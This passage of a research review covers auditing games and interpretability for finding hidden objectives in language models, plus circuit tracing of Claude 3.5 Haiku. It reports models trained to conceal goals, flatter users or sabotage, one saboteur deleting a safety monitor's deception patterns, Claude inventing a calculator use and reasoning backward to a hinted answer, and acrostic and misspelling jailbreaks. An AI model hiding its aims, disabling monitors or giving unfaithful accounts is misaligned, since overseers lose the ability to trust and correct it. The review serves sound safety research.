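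The game was unrealistic in other ways too. The researchers had trained the model to hide its objective, which a real developer would not do. More importantly, the documents explicitly described what was wrong with the model. A real objective might emerge from many scattered influences, with no passage that describes it. That would make the data harder to search, and perhaps SAEs harder to use, since researchers interpret features by reading the passages that activate them. The game also had only four teams, of different sizes and skills, so the researchers could not use it to rank the methods.

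### AI auditors and an open copy

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic gave the same game to an AI investigator that could chat with the model, search its data and use interpretability tools. A single investigator won 13% of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability and semantic search were the most important tools. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the investigator, so the rates may overstate its ability.

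Anthropic had not released the original model, so outsiders could not study it. In December, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They used the same invented documents but a simpler training method. The copy also exploited errors that they had held out of its training.

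Asking the copy to write as someone other than the assistant revealed its secret before the secrecy training but almost never did afterwards. The original model had only 100 steps of secrecy training, partly because longer training made its answers incoherent. Marks and colleagues had warned that more training might make the secret harder to extract. The results from the copy suggest they were right, though it also differed from the original in its base model and training method.

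Interpretability held up better. Sheshadri and colleagues used an existing SAE that had not been trained on the documents, and found a feature that was active when the model exploited many different errors. But in the original Llama, the feature responds to chemistry and technology as well as AI. An auditor who did not know the hidden objective might have overlooked it, and nobody ran a blind auditing game to test this.

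### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) then built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, to test the tools more widely. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or praising only the work of Anthropic researchers. They made four versions for each behaviour, combining two ways to instil it with two ways to train the model not to confess.

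An AI investigator audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools were black-box methods in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts and collected the answers:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
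| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper, the three black-box methods did no better than ordinary conversation. The investigator seldom used them well, and it never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs where that method was available.

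White-box tools helped mainly with the easiest models, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. SAEs added little overall, with some exceptions. In one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, SAEs raised the number of successful audits from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, while two of the black-box tools reached 15. Often the tools found evidence that the investigator could not use. In a model that cheated on programming tests, SAEs pointed to features about programming problems, but the investigator then asked generic questions about code.

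This does not directly contradict the result from July 2025. In the original game, the auditors could search the training data and had SAEs trained on the documents that revealed the secret. AuditBench offered neither. Interpretability may have looked stronger in 2025 partly because of that access, which a company's own auditors might have but outsiders usually would not.

AuditBench also supports the concern about documents that state the secret. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before any secrecy training, models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour confessed in about 51% of tests, compared with 9% for models trained on example conversations. The models trained on descriptions were also easier to audit. The average success rate across all the tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group, trained on descriptions, to 22.2% for the hardest, trained on examples and with stronger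 secrecy training. For the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### How the test models affect the results

Researchers call such deliberately flawed models "model organisms", after the laboratory animals that biologists study. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined how much the method of making them matters. They gave small models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They trained each quirk in up to seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

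How easily interpretability tools could detect a quirk still varied greatly. Detection was often harder when the researchers had worked the quirk into a model's normal training instead of adding it at the end, as is done with most test models. It was usually much harder still when a model had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. These results suggest that success on the usual test models overstates what the tools can do, but they may not carry over to large models, since the models tested had only about a billion parameters.

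*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) pointed out that training a quirk into a model can damage its general abilities, and that neither the 2025 paper nor AuditBench had reported checking for this. When Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of the models with harmless quirks, they found that one interpretability tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. A tool might therefore fail because the test model is damaged, even though it would work on a healthy one. In new models with medical biases, the pattern depended on the bias. Less damaged models revealed more about a racial bias, while those with better conversational ability revealed less about a gender bias. These are all correlations, so they do not establish that damage causes the difference.

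### A test of Anthropic's own audits

Anthropic now audits its models before release, and in January 2026 it tested a lighter version of that process. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. When one saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor, its fix was to delete the patterns that the monitor used to detect deception.

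An automated auditor tested the five models in about 2,100 conversations. A human researcher then had two hours to review the results and classified all five correctly, with more than 97% confidence about the three saboteurs. On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but its averages and overall summary did not reflect those warnings. The saboteurs were also harder to distinguish because even the harmless versions behaved worse than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

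The test was easier than the 2025 game in one important way, because nobody had trained the saboteur models to hide their aims. One would have revealed its plan to sabotage Anthropic if the auditor had asked it to complete a sentence outside the normal chat format, a method from the 2025 paper. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the audit would probably catch a Claude model that sabotaged the company openly. They did not address the harder cases, leaving models that conceal their aims or behave well because they recognise a test for later work.

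## Tracing the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Circuit tracing has a narrower aim than the audit of a model's objective. It tries to identify the internal steps that lead from a single prompt to the next word of the answer. Anthropic published two papers on it on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explained the method and developed it largely on a small 18-layer test model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), compared the method to a microscope.

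### From neurons to attribution graphs

Claude reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes the information at each position, using many units called neurons.

Single neurons are hard to interpret. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder can separate the concepts at one point in the model, but it does not show how one concept leads to the next, because the MLPs lie in between.

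Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to substitute for the MLPs. Each of its features reads the model's activity at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. One training penalty grew with the difference between the CLT's output and the real MLPs' output, summed over all layers. A second grew as more features became active and as they wrote more strongly. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

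The copy is imperfect. When the researchers replaced the test model's MLPs with its largest CLT, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. They had left out easy cases, in which the test model was at least 80% confident, so the match would probably be better on ordinary text. But Haiku's largest CLT had errors nearly twice as large as those of the test model's largest CLT.

To study a single prompt, the researchers built a "local replacement model". They froze the original model's attention patterns and added an error term at each layer and position to make up for what the CLT had missed. The result reproduces the original model's output exactly, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this is because the error terms absorb every failure of the CLT. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

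With attention frozen, researchers can calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to another. Each contribution is an edge in the attribution graph:

*A* = *a* × *w*

Here *a* is the activity of the source feature and *w* is the strength of its connection to the target. The target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the target becomes active if this sum passes a threshold. The following example uses invented numbers. Its target is a feature for saying "Austin", with a threshold of 1.5.

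| Source | Activity (*a*) | Connection (*w*) | Edge (*A*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Large city" feature | 2 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Error term | – | – | 0.3 |
| **Total input** | | | **3.0** |

The total is above 1.5, so the feature is active. Without the "Texas" edge the total would be 1.0, and the feature would be off.

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The researchers pruned the parts with little influence on the output, which typically removed 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then labelled the remaining features and grouped similar ones by hand. Anthropic estimated that the work took a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words.

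The graph describes a substitute model, so it gives only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppressed or strengthened features in the real model and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted. The influence of one feature on another in the graphs correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching the first one off. Predictions were fairly good one layer after a change but much worse many layers later.

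### Steps that the answer leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes. The cases show that certain mechanisms exist in Claude, but not how common they are.

In the simplest case, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude used the intermediate step rather than only recalling a memorised answer, although the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

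A medical example had a similar hidden step. Claude read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which is a symptom of the rival diagnosis, a bile system disorder.

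Claude also used many of the same features in different languages. The researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they had labelled multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, though only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in each language. They had to set the new features to six times their normal strength, so the test shows what the features can do under unusual conditions.

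For the sum 36 + 59, the graph had two main routes. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other worked out its last digit with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by saying that models learn to explain addition from text that people wrote, but develop their own ways of doing it.

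The interventions on this sum mostly fitted the graph. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if Claude had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The last-digit feature was also active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped Claude predict the year 1995, and swapping in a feature for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

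Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. In a joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations accept that transcoders can "shatter" such a structure into separate lookup features. Each graph also records only one calculation, so it does not directly show how a model adds numbers in general.

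### Invented facts and invented reasoning

Language models often make up facts about obscure subjects. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a name it had no information about, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. Claude declined to answer. The graph suggested that Claude declines by default, because features for being unable to answer are active in any conversation unless something suppresses them. For Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed them. When the researchers activated these familiar-name and known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Claude named a sport, such as chess.

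This mechanism may explain some errors that Claude makes without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he had not written. Features for familiar names were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. But activating the features for unknown names did not make Claude decline to answer about Jordan, and many of the tests needed very strong interventions. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

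The researchers also examined whether Claude's written reasoning matched its internal steps. For the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Claude working out the square root of 64, as its written reasoning said. Claude could not work out the cosine of 23,423 but claimed to have used a calculator, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. When the user suggested that the final answer to a problem was 4, Claude worked backwards. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude gave the cosine as 0.8 to reach 4. When the suggested answer changed, Claude's reasoning changed to match it, but in the square-root problem Claude still reached the correct result.

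This was an easy test for an auditor, because the researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) took a more systematic approach, using a classifier to predict from the structure of an attribution graph whether a written step is correct. This doesn't establish whether the step is honest, since a model can reach a correct answer by a route it does not describe.

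### The hidden objective from the inside

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the model from the auditing game, which pursued whatever it believed reward models score highly. They trained a CLT with 10 million features on ordinary text and the invented documents, without any conversations. One feature responded to descriptions of the reward-model errors. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. Training had apparently tied the objective to the assistant role.

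Suppressing this and related features made the model's strange behaviours less common:

- The chance that it would add verses about the writing of a poem fell from about 48% to 12%.
- After a question about law schools, the share of replies that told the user to call the emergency services fell from 42% to 6%. Reminders to vote fell from 56% to none.
- Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "vegetables" instead of "chocolate".

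The features for reward-model errors contributed to the chocolate, but the stronger paths ran straight from features for cooking. So the model had both the general objective and an ordinary habit that training had rewarded directly, and no one could have told them apart from its answers alone. The researchers knew the objective before they looked, which limits this result as evidence for auditing, as it did the comparison of tools after the game.

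### What the graphs miss

A graph treats the model's attention patterns as fixed, so it does not explain why the model moved information from one place to another. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that Claude answered "B" because a feature had marked B as correct, but not how the model had identified 1945.

The same gap affected a study of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of the words in a harmless phrase. Claude assembled the word letter by letter, without activating the features that usually lead to a refusal, and refused only after it had written a sentence of its answer. Features for the start of a new sentence seemed to trigger the refusal. When the researchers switched these features off but kept attention frozen, Claude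 still refused, in different words. It went on answering when they also let attention change, so the decisive step was in attention, which the graph leaves out.

Error terms can hide just as much of the model's computation. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. Lindsey and colleagues warned that their method would very likely miss important computation in a safety audit, and that finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that a model was safe.

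### The dispute over shortcuts

The most specific criticism is of the cross-layer transcoder's (CLT's) ability to write to all later layers. This ability makes graphs easier to read. Transcoders trained on each layer separately may show a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each passing the same information to the next, where a CLT shows one. But Ameisen and colleagues noticed that it also removed an interaction that looked real, in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthened each other.

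Critics argue that training encourages such omissions. Once an early feature is active, having it write to more layers adds little to the penalty, while activating a second feature later adds more. The CLT can therefore do better in training by going straight from the first step to the last.

To demonstrate this, the critics built a tiny network with four inputs and two layers. The first layer checked whether exactly one input in each pair was true, and the second checked whether this held for both pairs. A CLT reproduced every output without using any features in the second layer, as though the network had looked up the answer in one step.

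In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the critics compared explanations of how the model recites a standard software licence. With separate transcoders for each layer, the model appeared to use general grammar features and some memorisation, while with the CLT it appeared to rely almost entirely on memorisation. Nobody knows which steps Gemma actually takes, so the CLT could be the accurate one. The critics acknowledged this, and also that a toy problem with only 16 possible inputs may not represent real language models.

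Others replied that a single layer could solve the toy problem correctly, and that a shortcut matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The critics answered that two procedures can agree on every input, and that the purpose of a CLT is to show which one the model uses. That is a strong answer, since a researcher checking whether written reasoning is honest cares about the steps the model takes. The critics' most promising remedy is to penalise the writing to each layer separately, but someone who had tried a version of this on another model saw little difference.

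Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found, however, that CLTs in GPT-2 generally left less of the model's output to error terms than per-layer transcoders did, even with about the same number of parameters, though the gap was not dramatic.

The criticism affects some of the findings about Claude more than others. A tool that tends to skip steps is unlikely to have added a false step from Dallas to Texas, and the swap to California confirmed that step. The direct path from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful. However, graphs of Gemma 2 2B also contain a direct path, and the first open tools for that model used per-layer transcoders, so the CLT probably doesn't fully explain that path.

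### Open tools and outside replications

In May 2025 Anthropic released software that lets anyone make attribution graphs for open models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, two members of its fellowship programme developed the library, and Decode Research added it to Neuronpedia, a website where users can make and share graphs without running the software on their own computers. The software first covered Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs on the site by the time of the joint review.

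The review reported that several groups had reproduced many of the original findings, including the step through Texas in Gemma. The mechanisms were often less interesting than those in Haiku, because the models were much smaller.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* was a stricter test, since earlier researchers had already worked out part of the mechanism. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small has to continue with a number above 11. Goodfire's CLT matched the model's next token 59% of the time and produced features that favoured larger numbers. The earlier researchers had found neurons that adjusted to the starting year, but one of Goodfire's most influential features could favour 62 even when the war began in 1790. The CLT had found relevant parts of the mechanism but divided them up differently.

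### Does Claude plan its rhymes?

Later researchers have paid particular attention to the finding about poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. Anthropic's researchers had expected it to improvise until the last word and then choose a rhyme.

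Suppressing "rabbit" at that point produced a line ending in "habit", and injecting "green" produced one ending in "green". Claude also changed the earlier words so that the new ending made sense. In one poem, the researchers tried the intervention at each position, and it worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

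That figure measures how well the intervention worked, not how often Claude plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the CLT missed these features in the other poems or Claude does not always plan. The summary post left this out and stated that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead".

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning strictly. A model plans if its internal representation of a future word causes it to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it. They tested open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the largest model did this reliably, and it got worse at the task when its "accountant" features were switched off.

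The same models did little planning when writing couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't fit it any better than the original words had.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the intervention at the line break on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme at the end unchanged. The features used to inject the word might have been the wrong ones, so Jacopin also replaced Gemma's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could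 easily be chance.

Model size probably explains much of the disagreement with the Claude result. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used simple classifiers to detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, but found no clear sign of it in the smaller ones. This is weaker evidence than an intervention, because a model may contain information that it never uses. *What's the plan?* (2026) fits this pattern less well, because it reports planning in 23 open models, some with only a billion parameters. When Jacopin repeated one of its experiments, the intervention changed how often a model rhymed but could not select a particular word.

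Jacopin takes the negative result to mean that the finding is limited in scope, not that it is wrong. The interventions on Haiku remain the best evidence that a model plans a whole line towards its rhyme, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat them because the model and its CLT are private.

### Successor methods

Ameisen and colleagues expected better tools to replace the CLT. Some researchers have extended the graphs to cover attention, the largest gap in the original method. Others have tried to trace circuits through the model's own neurons, which would avoid using a trained substitute with its possible shortcuts. Hanna and Ameisen consider this promising, although neurons did clearly worse than transcoders in the March 2025 tests.

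*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) presents a way to reduce the hours of manual work by grouping related features automatically. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for training CLTs on larger models. Researchers have also adapted the method to models that handle images. In *DifFRACT* (2026), they replaced all 32 MLPs they were studying in an image generator with transcoders, and the generator still produced broadly the same pictures.

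For language models, the accuracy of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) remains a basic problem. In November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described the CLT as a better basis for circuit analysis, but reported that it matched the original model's predictions about 50% of the time.
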